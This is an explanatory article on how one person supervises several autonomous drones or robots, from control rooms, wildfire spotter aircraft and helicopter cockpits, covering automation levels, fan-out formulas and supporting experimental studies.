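# How one person supervises several autonomous systems from a distance or from the air

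## What it means to supervise several autonomous machines at once

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for automated machines, watches them work and steps in when needed, without steering them continuously. The term applies wherever one person is responsible for several machines that mostly run themselves, such as survey drones, uncrewed aircraft flying beside a fighter, robot taxis or software agents that write code. The job has many titles, including operator, pilot, mission commander and remote assistant. Here, "supervisor" covers all of them, and "unit" means any single vehicle, robot or software agent in the supervisor's charge.

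Suppose a supervisor is watching six drones on a map as they search a flooded valley for stranded people, each flying back and forth over its own strip. Drone 2's camera picks up a warm shape on a roof, and a request to fly lower for a closer look appears on the screen. Within seconds, drone 5 stops short of a power line missing from its map and requests a new route. The supervisor opens drone 2's picture first. Meanwhile, drone 4's camera has frozen. The drone keeps flying its strip and its symbol keeps moving across the map. The software raises no alert because it is still receiving pictures and doesn't check whether they change.

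Under manual control, the supervisor would fly each drone by hand and could not manage six. Under full autonomy, drone 2 would go lower or stay put according to its program, without human input. Supervisory control covers the wide range between the two. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, divide the work of running a drone into nested loops, which helps show where the human fits in that range. The innermost loop keeps the aircraft stable. The next takes it along its route, on time and clear of forbidden areas. The outermost manages the mission and the sensors or weapons on board. Checking that everything still works spans all three loops.

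When an inner loop fails, the loops outside it fail too, since a drone that cannot stay level cannot follow a route. A person who has to work in the innermost loop, even for one aircraft, has little attention left for anything else. Cummings and Mitchell therefore hold that this loop must run entirely without a human before one person can supervise several drones. The drones in the flooded valley meet this condition. Drone 5 has a routing problem and drone 2 has a mission question, both of which are a supervisor's job to handle. Drone 4 has a health problem, but nobody is checking the drones' health at that moment.

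### Approval and veto

In a 1978 report on undersea vehicles, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out a ten-level scale, which engineers still use, for how much a supervisor leaves to the machine. It runs from level 1, where the human does everything, to level 10, where the computer acts on its own and ignores the human. The step from level 5 to level 6 is the interesting one for someone supervising several units. At level 5, called management by consent, the computer suggests an action and carries it out only if the human approves. At level 6, called management by exception, the computer announces the action and goes ahead unless the human vetoes it within a set time.

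Requiring a supervisor's approval and giving the supervisor a veto have different effects when the supervisor is too busy to respond. If drone 2 needs approval to descend, it hovers over the roof, draining its battery, until the supervisor has finished with drone 5. If the supervisor only holds a veto, drone 2 descends when the time to object runs out, perhaps into an aerial that the supervisor would have seen by glancing at the picture.

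Cummings and Mitchell tested a veto arrangement in a simulation in which 12 participants each ran four drones on a mission against air defences. For one group, the software armed and fired the weapons after showing a box for up to 30 seconds in which the operator could stop it. This group had less to do and scored highest on questions about the current situation, though the difference was only marginally significant. They were no better at judging what would happen next. They also destroyed more targets that commanders had already withdrawn than the two groups with intermediate levels of automation. Cummings and Mitchell interpreted this as complacency, with operators leaving the computer to act and no longer checking its actions against the updated orders.

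That reading is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Only three people worked at each level of automation, and the difference in wrong targets destroyed between levels was not statistically significant. The group that armed and fired everything by hand also made more of these errors than the two intermediate groups, which complacency about automation cannot explain. Busyness had a much clearer effect. Across all groups, participants destroyed seven wrong targets in the sessions with many changes of plan and one in the sessions with fewer.

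In earlier experiments with up to four simulated drones, Heath Ruff and colleagues found that approval worked better than manual control, but their results for the veto were mixed. The evidence therefore does not settle whether approval or a veto is better in general. Cummings and Mitchell base their practical advice on how serious a mistake would be. They doubt that a veto is good enough for releasing weapons, where one wrong automatic action could do great harm, and consider more automation suitable for reconnaissance. A designer can also use different arrangements within the same job. The flood drones, for example, could change altitude subject to a veto and still need approval to drop a life raft.

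### Words for time and attention

Neglect time is how long a unit keeps performing acceptably without the supervisor's attention. A drone on a clear strip might have ten minutes of it, while Drone 5, in front of its power line, has none left. Neglect time therefore depends on the unit, the task and the surroundings, so a figure measured over open fields is of little use over a town.

Interaction time is how long the supervisor needs to bring one unit back to acceptable performance. It includes working out what the unit was doing and what went wrong, which can easily take longer than the correction itself.

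Fan-out is the number of units one supervisor can handle effectively. It rises when units can go longer without attention or need less of it each time, and a simple formula relates the three quantities. A fan-out figure depends on what the supervisor has to do for each unit. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) reports a study of experienced military drone operators in a simulated control room. With a moderate amount of automation, an operator could supervise up to 15 aircraft when the job was to monitor their health and status, but at most three when it included managing the missions and cameras.

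Wait time is the time a unit needs attention but does not get it. A drone may wait because the supervisor is busy with another one, which ends when he has dealt with that drone, or because he does not know that anything is wrong, which can go on indefinitely. One overloaded participant in the Cummings and Mitchell experiment left a drone circling at a target for nearly five minutes before he noticed that it had stopped carrying out its plan. He had been trying to manage all four drones at once, and missed six targets. Another participant in the same kind of session attended to two drones at a time, deliberately neglected the others, and missed three. Deliberate neglect seems to have led to fewer missed targets than accidental neglect, though two participants can only illustrate the difference.

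Situation awareness has three parts: noticing what the units and their surroundings are doing, understanding what it means, and anticipating what will happen next. The supervisor over the valley fails at the first part with drone 4, and the moving symbol on the map makes the failure harder to catch. Workload is the mental demand on the supervisor. Researchers measure it with questionnaires, with body signals such as heart rate, or by giving people a second task and seeing how much their performance on it drops. Cummings and Mitchell, for example, had operators answer commanders' questions in a chat window during the mission. Low workload does not guarantee good awareness, because a supervisor with almost nothing to do can lose track of six drones as completely as an overloaded one.

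A safe state is what a unit does when it cannot continue or gets no answer, such as stopping, parking, circling or returning to base. Drone 5 entered one when it stopped short of the power line. A safe state gives the supervisor more time but usually has a drawback, since a hovering drone drains its battery and a car stopped in a junction is an obstacle. The unit must also detect that something is wrong before it can enter a safe state. Drone 4 never entered one because nothing on board registered a fault.

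### Three places to supervise from

Where the supervisor sits changes most of these quantities. Three vantage points recur.

| Vantage point | What the supervisor sees | Where delay comes from | Other duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control room | A map and status readings for all units; camera pictures from a few | The data link, and the time until the supervisor next looks at that unit | Reports and questions from commanders or clients |
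| Remote desk that answers requests | The unit that has called, from the moment it calls | The data link, the queue for a free person, and the time that person needs to grasp the scene | Calls from other units |
| Cockpit of another aircraft | A display on board, and sometimes the units themselves through the window | Usually a short radio path, then the wait until the crew has a hand free | Flying or commanding the aircraft, and staying out of danger |

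The control room gives the fullest picture, but operators may not see the data in time. Porat and colleagues began their studies with the then-routine manual health check. Five operators each looked after five drones. Every drone had 13 health readings, which the operator compared with a paper checklist, and the screen showed one drone at a time. Checking each drone took about five minutes, so a full round took about 25, and a fault that appeared just after a check could go unseen for nearly that long, however fast the radio link. The researchers call this procedure archaic by now, and they later added coloured fault warnings to the display. Still, it shows how much of the delay in a control room can come from the screen.

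Roughly speaking, a robotaxi that is unsure how to proceed sends a request to a remote operator, who has not been following the car and has to make sense of both it and the street, perhaps without having seen either before. This saves operators' time because nobody spends any on units that are doing well. But it depends entirely on the units sending requests, so Drone 4 would never have come to a remote operator's attention.

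A supervisor in a cockpit is in the same weather as the units, and often in the same danger, and may notice things the sensors miss. But flying the aircraft comes first, so a request that arrives during a landing or an attack will wait, even if it needs only a one-word reply. Units supervised from a cockpit therefore need a long neglect time or a dependable safe state, and preferably both.

### The supervisor above a wildfire

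People already supervise several crewed aircraft at once. Over a large wildfire in the United States, an air tactical group supervisor circles in an aeroplane, normally 2,500 feet above the ground, and coordinates the airtankers and helicopters working below. The details here come from the December 2024 edition of the US National Wildfire Coordinating Group's standards for the role, NWCG (2024). A March 2025 version has since replaced it, according to the web page for the standards, NWCG's *PMS 505* (2025). A large difference from supervising drones is that these aircraft have pilots. Each pilot flies the aircraft, looks out for the others and can decline a mission as too hazardous, so the supervisor can rely on judgement that a drone's software may lack. A separate pilot also flies the supervisor's own aeroplane, so the supervisor can watch from the cockpit without having to fly. Even so,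 NWCG considers the work mentally demanding enough to call for a relief supervisor when any one flight will last more than four hours. Drones have begun to enter this airspace too, and NWCG's *Aerial Supervision Transition Checklist* (2025), which supervisors use when one takes over from another, lists them beside airtankers and helicopters.

The fire procedures are also a good place to try out four questions that apply to any case of one person and many units.

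Over a fire, the supervisor gives orders by radio in scripted phrases. The supervisor names the target, the portion of the load to drop, the hazards and the way out, and the tanker pilot confirms and decides how to fly the drop. The supervisor must then say "clear to drop" on the final approach, and a pilot who does not hear it should go around. Level 5 of the Sheridan and Verplank scale works the same way, because the machine does not act without the human's approval. Anybody, including the crew on the ground, can call for a go-around at any time.

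While nobody is attending to an aircraft at a fire, its pilot keeps it in a safe state learned beforehand. An arriving pilot calls in at 12 nautical miles from the fire and stays at least 7 miles out until cleared. Pilots waiting for a turn fly an oval in an assigned holding area and keep apart by sight. A pilot whose radios have all failed finds a safe altitude and returns to base.

Position reports are the main thing that draws the supervisor's attention. Pilots call in at agreed checkpoints, such as a ridge, a river or a lookout tower, and need clearance to continue past some of them. A missed call is itself a warning, provided someone is keeping track. The flood search had no such routine, and a frozen camera went unnoticed.

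When many aircraft need help at once, the supervisor can line them up and clear them to the target one by one, or send them to holding areas. The supervisor can also pass some of them to a colleague, either a helicopter coordinator or the pilot of a leadplane, the small aircraft that guides tankers on their runs. Under NWCG's handoff procedure, the supervisor offers the aircraft by call sign, the colleague repeats the call signs and accepts, and the supervisor confirms. If the workload is still too high, aircraft stay at their base. In its safety assessment, NWCG rates a supervisor having too many aircraft as an occasional hazard with critical consequences. Its instruction on span of control is to limit the number of aircraft according to visibility, routing procedures and communications, but it sets no figure.

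## Laboratory models of how many vehicles one operator can handle

The wildfire standards leave the number of aircraft to the supervisor's judgement on the day, but robotics researchers have tried to calculate it. The measures they use come from Brigham Young University. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), Olsen and Goodrich proposed judging a robot by how long it can go without attention and how much of its user's attention it takes up. Soon afterwards, in *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood gave an equation for the number of robots one person can run.

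### The fan-out formula

Suppose a drone needs 30 seconds of attention, flies acceptably by itself for 180 seconds, and then needs another 30. In each cycle of 210 seconds, its supervisor is free for 180. Other drones of the same kind also need 30 seconds each, so six of them fit into the free time. With the first drone, that makes seven:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1 = 180 / 30 + 1 = 7

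Dividing the whole cycle by the interaction time gives the same answer:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = 210 / 30 = 7

With an eighth drone, a full round would take 240 seconds. Each drone would then be alone for 210 seconds and would perform below the acceptable level for the last 30. With seven, the supervisor returns to each drone just in time to prevent this, but has to work every second of the mission.

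Halving the interaction time to 15 seconds raises the estimate to 13, and so does doubling the neglect time to 360 seconds. In theory, a better control screen can therefore help as much as a more capable drone.

The number of robots one person can supervise depends heavily on what level of performance counts as acceptable. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) describes a robot's performance as a curve that falls while the supervisor is away and rises again during an interaction. The neglect time ends when the curve falls to a chosen threshold. If the people running the flood search set a stricter threshold and the neglect time shrinks to 90 seconds, the same drones and supervisor give a fan-out of four. Performance also keeps falling for a moment after the supervisor returns, because it takes time to grasp what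 the robot has been doing. To keep performance above the threshold, the supervisor has to return slightly before the curve reaches it.

The formula assumes that the robots are identical and independent. Crandall and colleagues call robots independent if no robot can do another's job and no robot's performance depends on another's. Two robots pushing one heavy crate are not independent, because the supervisor cannot attend to one and ignore the other.

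The assumption that the robots are identical is the easier one to drop. For a mixed team, Crandall and colleagues replace the formula with a test of whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the supervisor to deal with all the others. Suppose a ground robot joins the flood search and has to move through rubble. It can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 40 seconds of help. Two drones need 60 seconds of help in total, so the team of three just passes. A third drone raises that total to 90 seconds, and the team fails. The supervisor could have handled seven drones without the ground robot, but with it the team is limited to three robots.

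### Adding the time that vehicles wait

The timetable for seven drones works only if they request help in strict rotation. Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, list the formula's assumptions, none of which holds for real people: requests arrive one at a time, and the supervisor answers each immediately, is never idle while a vehicle needs something, and always attends to the right vehicle.

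Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added wait time to the formula. They add up the waits from queues and from lost situation awareness and put the total below the line:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + wait time) + 1

A drone also waits while the supervisor is working out what to do about it, but the interaction time already includes that delay.

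If each of the flood drones waits 10 seconds in a queue and another 20 seconds because nobody has noticed its problem, the estimate falls by 43%, from 7 drones to 180 / (30 + 30) + 1 = 4. If the unnoticed wait grows to 110 seconds, the estimate is 2.2, which means two drones. Faster interactions also help less, because they don't shorten the waits. Cutting the interaction time from 30 to 15 seconds raised the original estimate from 7 to 13, but it raises the corrected one only from 4 to 5.

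The formula fits one kind of wait better than the other. When a supervisor sits idle and overlooks a drone's problem, that time is lost, so it makes sense to add it to the time the drone takes up, which is now 30 seconds of attention and 20 of inattention. But when drone 5 waits in a queue while the supervisor works on drone 2, the formula has already counted those seconds as drone 2's interaction time. Adding them as drone 5's wait time counts them twice.

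Cummings and Mitchell count any wait as extra interaction time, which is reasonable if the concern is the drone's performance, since it performs badly until the supervisor attends to it. But a supervisor willing to let each drone wait 30 seconds can handle eight of them, one more than the original formula allows. The corrected formula in effect penalizes poor service, and the size of the penalty is partly a matter of choice.

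### Where the waits came from

The wait times in the paper come from the four-drone mission against air defences, in which each participant used one of four versions of the planning display. The first was a table of times and targets. The second showed the same information as a coloured timeline. The third added software that highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested moving a deadline to relieve them. The fourth was the veto version. Each participant did two 30-minute sessions, one with 7 unexpected changes of plan and one with 13.

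The researchers calculated waiting times from mouse clicks and time stamps. They counted a queue wait when a participant finished with one drone and went straight to another that already needed help, and an awareness wait when a drone needed help while the participant was doing nothing. Queue waits averaged 35 seconds. Awareness waits averaged 264 seconds but varied enormously. Drones also waited an average of 82 seconds while a participant worked on their problem. Awareness waits made up 63% of all waiting time in the quieter sessions and 72% in the busier ones, so the questionable double counting of queue waits matters less than it might.

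For the busier sessions, including the time drones spent waiting for the operator lowered the estimated fan-out, the number of vehicles one person can handle, by 36% to 67%, depending on the display. The drop was 36% in the version where software fired the weapons unless the supervisor vetoed it. Few tasks queued up for the supervisor in that version, but people still failed to notice drones that needed a new route.

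In the busier sessions, users of the third version, with its warnings and suggestions, scored significantly lower than users of any other display, including the plain table. Cummings and Mitchell trace this to a button for requesting a later deadline. Participants became absorbed in smoothing out busy periods that might never arrive, while drones needed immediate help. Each suggestion solved one clash but could create another later. The display also used the same highlighting for likely clashes five minutes away and much less likely ones 15 minutes away, and participants under pressure treated both as equally certain.

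This result may not generalise, as Cummings and Mitchell acknowledge, because only three people used each display. The number of plan changes clearly affected both queue and awareness waits. The display's effect on queue waits was only marginally significant, and its effect on awareness waits across all sessions was not significant.

The corrected formula is also difficult to use for planning. Wait times depend on the number of drones and how the supervisor copes with them, so someone has to test people in the simulation before using the formula to calculate how many drones those people can manage.

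### Testing the estimates in a maze

Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, tested whether measurements from one team size could predict the best team size. Twelve people directed teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots to fetch objects from a maze within eight minutes. The robots found their own way to a goal the participant set, and a warning appeared when one arrived or needed help. To pick up an object, the participant had to find a named city on a map of the United States, which stood in for identifying something on camera. When time ran out, the maze blew up and destroyed any robots still inside. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots lost.

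Participants collected more objects as the team grew from two robots to six, but did not collect more with eight. They also lost more robots in teams of six or eight than in teams of two or four. Crandall and Cummings put the best team size between four and six, depending on how much a robot is worth compared with an object.

They then took the measurements from each team size separately and fed them into four ways of estimating fan-out.

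| Method | What it uses | How it did |
|---|---|---|
| Activity count | The average number of robots active at once | The estimate rose with the size of the team measured, and reached about 4 with eight robots |
| Original formula | Neglect time and interaction time | The estimate rose almost in step with the team, and fell between 4 and 6 only with six or eight robots |
| Formula with waits | Neglect, interaction and wait times | Similar estimates from every team size, but all too low |
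| Performance curves | Interaction time, and average performance with and without attention | An estimate of 5 from the six-robot team and 3 from the others |

The original formula went wrong because neglect time was not stable. Between teams of two and eight robots, interaction time differed by little more than two seconds, but neglect time rose sharply. With only two robots, participants had spare time and kept adjusting routes. Crandall and Cummings counted a neglect period as over whenever the participant stepped in again, so the measured times were short. With eight robots, participants left each one alone until it reached its goal, and they sent robots deeper into the maze, which took longer. A designer who tested only two robots would have measured a short neglect time and concluded that one operator could not handle many more.

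This is a problem for one of the formula's main advantages. Crandall and colleagues proposed a way to measure neglect and interaction times in experiments with a single robot, which takes much less work than testing teams of every size. They gave the person a second task during these experiments, which should discourage unnecessary adjustments to the robot, but a second task on a screen may not compete for attention in the way that seven other robots do.

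Cummings and Mitchell respond to complaints about accuracy by saying that their formula sets an upper limit on how many vehicles a person can control, rather than predicting the actual number. An upper limit of seven would rule out a manufacturer's promise of 20 drones per supervisor, even if the true number is three. But in the maze, the corrected formula gave estimates below the team size at which people did best, which an upper limit should not do. This may be because the two numbers measure different things. The formula estimates how many robots a person can keep above an acceptable level of performance, while the maze score rewarded objects brought out. Six robots that sometimes stand idle can bring out more objects than three robots that are always working.

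Crandall and Cummings concluded that averages were not enough. They built a computer simulation that used the whole spread of measured times and a model of how people chose the next robot, and ran it 10,000 times for each prediction. Its predictions matched the observed results fairly well but were slightly pessimistic, and they became less accurate the further they extrapolated. Predictions for eight robots from data on two were among the weakest.

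### Choosing which vehicle to help

The times in the formula don't measure whether the supervisor helped the right robot. In the maze study, Crandall and Cummings estimated this by working out a near-best choice for each moment and counting how often participants made it. Participants made that choice less often as the robot team grew.

Nehme and Cummings divide the problem into how often a supervisor checks on a vehicle, how long they stay with it, which one they take next, and whether they group vehicles, for example by treating all those on the coast as one job. The order matters most when the vehicles or their tasks differ. First come, first served is a sensible rule for six identical drones, but not if one of them is over a person stranded on a roof.

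In a later study with the same maze, *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, Crandall and Cummings (2008) show how people get these choices wrong. The scores of their 64 participants again peaked with four to six vehicles and seemed to fall with eight. Participants with eight could have avoided the drop by leaving two vehicles outside the maze, and some did leave two outside. But the average participant with eight sent more than six in within the first minute, sent too many back in towards the end, and spent the last minute trying to rescue them. Fan-out was therefore limited partly because people did not recognise how many vehicles they could handle.

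The researchers tried to fix this with computer-generated advice. They sorted the vehicles' situations into five kinds, such as waiting for a task or ready to pick something up, and used an algorithm to search for the best priority order for each minute of the mission. Under the resulting plan, operators would stop sending vehicles in during the last three minutes and put off most route corrections until the sixth minute. The model predicted that people who followed this plan would lose far fewer vehicles.

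Twelve new participants then supervised eight vehicles in three ways. They chose each vehicle themselves, chose with the computer's recommendations highlighted, or pressed a button marked "Next" and received the vehicle the computer picked. The scores did not differ significantly, though the average was slightly lower when the computer picked. Participants' choices matched the computer's recommendations about 60% of the time when these were highlighted and about 50% of the time when they were hidden.

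When the computer picked the vehicle, each interaction took about 1.6 seconds longer than in the earlier study. Crandall and Cummings think participants needed the extra time to understand the vehicle's situation because they had not chosen the vehicle themselves. When the researchers added the longer interactions to their model, its predictions matched the results. Operators apparently gain some of this understanding while choosing a vehicle, so a system that chooses for them does not save all the time that choosing took.

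### How often software should suggest a new plan

In the maze, the participant assigned the tasks. Vehicles can also divide the work among themselves, using software that keeps searching for a better division as conditions change and sends proposed changes to the supervisor for approval. Better plans should help, but every proposal interrupts the supervisor.

Suppose the supervisor of the flood drones, who could otherwise handle seven drones, needs 10 seconds to review each new plan. If the software proposes a plan every two minutes, reviewing takes a twelfth of the supervisor's time, leaving enough for six drones. If it proposes one every 30 seconds, reviewing takes a third of the time, leaving enough for only four.

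Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, tested three rates of replanning in a simulation where one person supervised a network of different vehicles. Rapid replanning could cause a high workload and eventually worsen the whole system's performance. People who did not follow the software's timing did worst. They ignored its prompts to consider a new plan and forced rapid replans of their own, which added to their workload and kept the vehicles from working at full capacity. People with negative attitudes towards drones also tended to do badly. Those who had played video games collaborated more with the software and did better.

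The link between ignoring prompts and poor results is a correlation, so it doesn't establish that operators should obey the software. Somebody who is already losing track of the mission may ignore a prompt because there is no time to look at it. The researchers draw lessons for selecting and training operators. Another option is to let operators set the rate of prompts, as in a follow-up experiment, *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*. Most participants changed the rate, and they favoured particular intervals whichever rate they had started with. This suggests that people have their own working rhythm, which a designer could measure before fixing the rate.

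### Leaving some capacity unused

A supervisor at full fan-out is always busy, but Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. In the flood example, 70% of the 210-second cycle is 147 seconds, enough for four drones at 30 seconds each, which happens to match the number calculated from wait times.

In 2010, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo at Brigham Young questioned whether maximising fan-out was the right aim. For *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, they had 48 people search simulated buildings for bombs, 16 working alone and 32 in pairs. Some had six bomb-detecting robots, and others had eight mine-clearing robots as well. Each member of a pair controlled over 35% fewer robots than a person working alone. When they had both kinds of robot, people in pairs also reported less mental effort and answered 42% more of a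 simulated commander's questions.

Despite this spare capacity, the pairs found few extra mines. In 20 minutes, a person working alone found 28 on average, and a pair found about 30 together. Whetten and colleagues attribute the small difference to the task. Most of the mines lay around the entrances to buildings, and once the robots had cleared those, the rest were hard to find even for operators with attention to spare.

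They therefore used a computer simulation to test the effect of spare capacity. Each simulated robot's performance rose steadily while it had attention and fell steadily without it, and a supervisor with time to spare could attend to a robot before it reached the lower threshold. For robots that ran alone 90% of the time, the fan-out formula gives ten robots per supervisor, but total performance was highest with five, which left half the supervisor's capacity free. Two simulated supervisors with five robots each also performed better than one with ten, even after the researchers deducted 20% for the effort of coordinating.

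The 50% figure is not a reliable guide to staffing. Whetten and colleagues say that it depends on the model's assumptions, and some of those assumptions favour the result. In the model, an extra visit always helps a robot that is below its best, whereas Crandall and colleagues note that a real supervisor sometimes makes things worse by stepping in. The model also includes no penalty for switching between robots. The simulation does show how the formula can mislead. The formula requires only that every robot's performance stay acceptable, so it ignores what a supervisor could achieve by making a few robots work well.

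### Four Predators under one pilot

The US Air Force tried a version of this with real aircraft, using a ground station called Multi-Aircraft Control. From it, one pilot could fly four MQ-1 Predators, armed reconnaissance drones that normally had a pilot each. *Predators fly first four-ship sorties* (U.S. Air Force) describes operational tests over southern Nevada in which crews flew two aircraft at a time for two days and then four at a time for two more. According to *Nellis unit incorporates newest Predator control system* (Dumboski, 2006), the system became operational in March 2006 and flew its first mission in support of the war in Iraq.

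Each of the pilot's four Predators kept its own sensor operator, who worked the camera, so four aircraft needed five people instead of eight. The pilot could actively engage a target with one aircraft while the other three flew near stationary targets. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Expanding Creech UAV Capabilities*, Lieutenant General Donald Hoffman, then the Air Force's military deputy for acquisition, described a similar division of labour. He said that for many missions, sensor operators could handle simple jobs such as watching a site, and the pilot could take over for an airstrike. Creech Air Force Base in Nevada had one such console at the time.

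In fan-out terms, this was a mixed team. Three aircraft circling over fixed sites have long neglect times, while the one carrying out an attack has almost none. The team fails the test for mixed teams as soon as any of the circling aircraft needs the pilot. If two aircraft find something to attack at once, one has to wait.

Multi-Aircraft Control did not become the normal way to fly the Predator. A February 2013 copy of a U.S. Air Force fact sheet still lists the crew as one pilot and one sensor operator per aircraft. Air Combat Command's *RQ-1/MQ-1 Predator Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (Retired)* shows that the aircraft has since left service. Neither source gives the reason the standard crew stayed the same.

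The idea returned with the MQ-9, a larger drone. The trade site UAS Vision describes a demonstration of a Multi-Mission Controller that lets one pilot operate several aircraft. When one of the aircraft is assigned a strike or another fast-changing task, the pilot hands it over to a separate ground station with its own crew. This keeps one pilot from having to handle two attacks at once, provided that a crew is standing by, and that crew should be included in any count of how many aircraft each person can handle.

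## Helicopter crews guiding several drones from the cockpit

A helicopter crew directing several drones must also fly the helicopter, and it has no other crew to take over a drone that needs close attention, as a ground-based pilot of several MQ-9s does. Researchers at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, a university of the German armed forces, have worked for more than a decade on ways for helicopter crews to direct several reconnaissance drones. They test most of their ideas in simulators flown by military helicopter pilots.

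In a typical mission, the helicopter carries troops to a landing zone while three drones fly ahead and look for threats along the route. One pilot flies the helicopter. The other, the commander, plans the mission and directs and supervises the drones. Brand and Schulte (2021), in *Workload-adaptive and task-specific support for cockpit crews*, point out that the commander has to follow events in several places at once and has less attention for the helicopter, so more of the work on board falls to the pilot flying.

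### From an order to a picture of the landing zone

In early simulator experiments, guiding drones from waypoint to waypoint caused crews severe problems. The Munich researchers therefore use task-based guidance, in which the commander gives a drone a task and software on the drone works out the steps. *Optimization-Based Automated Tasking for Complex Multi-Drone Missions* (Mendes Pedro and Schulte, 2025) defines a task as a target, an action and any special conditions.

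Rudnick (2024), in *Variable Automationsgrade in der UAV-Missionsführung*, describes a touch-screen map for assigning such tasks. For example, to find out whether a landing zone is safe, the commander taps the zone and chooses "Recon" from a menu of possible tasks. The menu is coloured to match the selected drone.

The drone's software then plans how to reach the landing zone and observe it. A route planner supplies several flight paths that clear the terrain and avoid enemy units and no-fly zones. A second planner supplies four patterns for observing the landing zone without flying over it. The software simulates combinations of these paths and patterns and picks one, usually in less than a second. On the map, the arrow from the drone to the landing zone is dashed during planning and solid once the plan is ready. The commander can zoom in to see the individual steps and the exact route,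 or simply press "Execute".

The drone then flies the route and scans the zone with its camera. A ring around its symbol shows its progress. The commander can open the camera picture in a side window, stop the scan and fix the camera on anything suspicious. The commander must still judge from the pictures whether the helicopter can land.

If something goes wrong on the way, a coloured warning appears. Red means a danger to the mission, such as the loss of the drone, and yellow means a delay or poor pictures. For an upcoming problem, the warning shows how many seconds remain, so the commander can judge whether there is time to finish something else first. Some warnings come with a button for a new plan, and a drone in a threatened area also gets a "Retreat" button.

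This arrangement keeps interaction times short and gives the drones long neglect times, but the commander can cause delays by stepping in. If the commander is still using the camera when the drone needs it for the next step, the drone displays a warning and waits. A commander who gets distracted after inspecting a suspicious truck may therefore hold up the whole reconnaissance.

### Changing the details of a task

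An earlier version of the system accepted only tasks and was too rigid when unexpected problems came up. Rudnick therefore let the commander change details too, for example by dragging waypoints, redrawing part of a route or setting the altitude. Most of these controls become available only after the commander has given the drone a task. Because the new route is then linked to a task, the software can warn the commander if the change would defeat the task's purpose, and it can adjust the rest of the plan.

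Rudnick cites two accidents that show why access and checks matter. In 2016, a drone on a test flight in Belgium briefly lost its radio link and went into an emergency mode that its operators could not cancel. Because of a second fault, it missed its emergency landing point, flew about 110 nautical miles and crashed in northern France when its fuel ran out. In 1999, a Global Hawk reconnaissance drone accelerated to 155 knots while taxiing and ran off the tarmac, because someone had programmed that speed by mistake and nothing had checked it.

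Giving the drone the task also helps when the radio link fails. The drone keeps following the route the commander drew by hand. If that route becomes impossible, the software makes its own plan for the original task.

The method depends on the commander choosing the right task. If the commander enters the wrong one, the software will help carry it out. If no task on the menu fits the situation, the commander has to enter an unsuitable one to reach the controls. Rudnick acknowledges both problems and says solving the first would require a separate assistant that recognises what the commander is trying to do.

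In *Experimental Evaluation of a Scalable Autonomy Concept for Cognitive Agents* (Rudnick and Schulte, 2017), German military personnel flew reconnaissance missions with a small drone, some in real flight and some in simulation. Depending on the test condition, they could only give the drone tasks, could use all its detailed controls freely, or could use those controls after entering a task. Access to the detailed controls significantly improved mission performance, and workload stayed normal. In Rudnick's thesis, which included flights directed by an operator at a ground station, performance in those flights was also better with the task-first rule than with free access. Neither result shows how often a commander with three drones and a helicopter would have time to redraw a route.

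### An assistant that watches the crew

Even with task-based guidance, a busy commander may forget to send a drone ahead, and a busy pilot may forget a checklist. Brand and Schulte therefore added a cockpit assistant, separate from the software on the drones. It is meant to intervene as late as possible and give only as much help as the crew needs.

The assistant has a stored model of all the tasks that can come up in a mission, broken down into small steps. It compares the mission plan with this model to work out which steps are due and when. It infers what each pilot is doing from eye tracking, speech, button presses and movements of the controls. A single signal can be ambiguous, since a pilot who is talking may be addressing the other pilot or air traffic control. The assistant therefore weighs all the evidence and counts a task as under way if the support for it exceeds 50%.

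The assistant estimates workload from the tasks that appear to be under way. Each task has eight values that describe how much it demands of abilities such as spatial vision, listening to speech or using the hands. The assistant combines these values and adds to the total when tasks compete for the same ability. Flying a take-off and finding the helicopter on the map both rely heavily on spatial vision, so doing them together gives a high estimate. The assistant runs the same calculation on upcoming steps to predict an overload.

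An overdue step, a predicted overload or a sudden event, such as a system failure or a threat to a drone, prompts the assistant to consider stepping in. Its response depends on how much the crew can still handle:

- If nobody is working on the problem but the crew has enough capacity to deal with it, the assistant gives a hint. It puts a message on the display and highlights the relevant objects.
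- If the problem would overload the crew, it simplifies the task. It may offer a button that carries out a suggested solution, or have other software do more of the planning.
- If the crew cannot cope and the risk is high or extreme, it may take the task over. A synthetic voice announces the task, which also appears in a list on the display.

In one simulated mission, a pilot accidentally switched on the landing lights over an area where enemies might have been watching. The pilot was flying low and had little attention to spare, so the assistant added a button to its warning. The pilot turned the lights off by pressing a matching button on the control stick.

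Another pilot took off in a heavily loaded helicopter as enemy troops approached from the south. The after-take-off checklist was urgent because it activated the helicopter's electronic defences, but the pilot had completed only one of its three parts. The assistant detected that the pilot was busy with the take-off and with finding the helicopter on the map, so it completed the checklist itself. The pilot rated the support and the timing 6 out of 7, and the clarity of the intervention 5.

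The assistant can also take over assigning tasks to the drones. One commander was busy with one drone's reconnaissance and forgot to assign a drone to the next part of the helicopter's route. The assistant had the planning software suggest the missing task, then accepted the suggestion for the commander because the helicopter was about to reach that stretch. Normally, the commander would have had to approve it.

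### What the pilots thought of the help

Seven military helicopter pilots, averaging about 3,900 flight hours, took part in the trials. They formed four crews, with one pilot serving in two. After about two days of training, they spent three days flying six transport, medical evacuation and rescue missions with three drones. The missions lasted 46 minutes on average. The researchers filled them with sudden threats and changes of plan to provoke mistakes, since trained pilots make few under normal conditions. The pilots found the missions very stressful but realistic.

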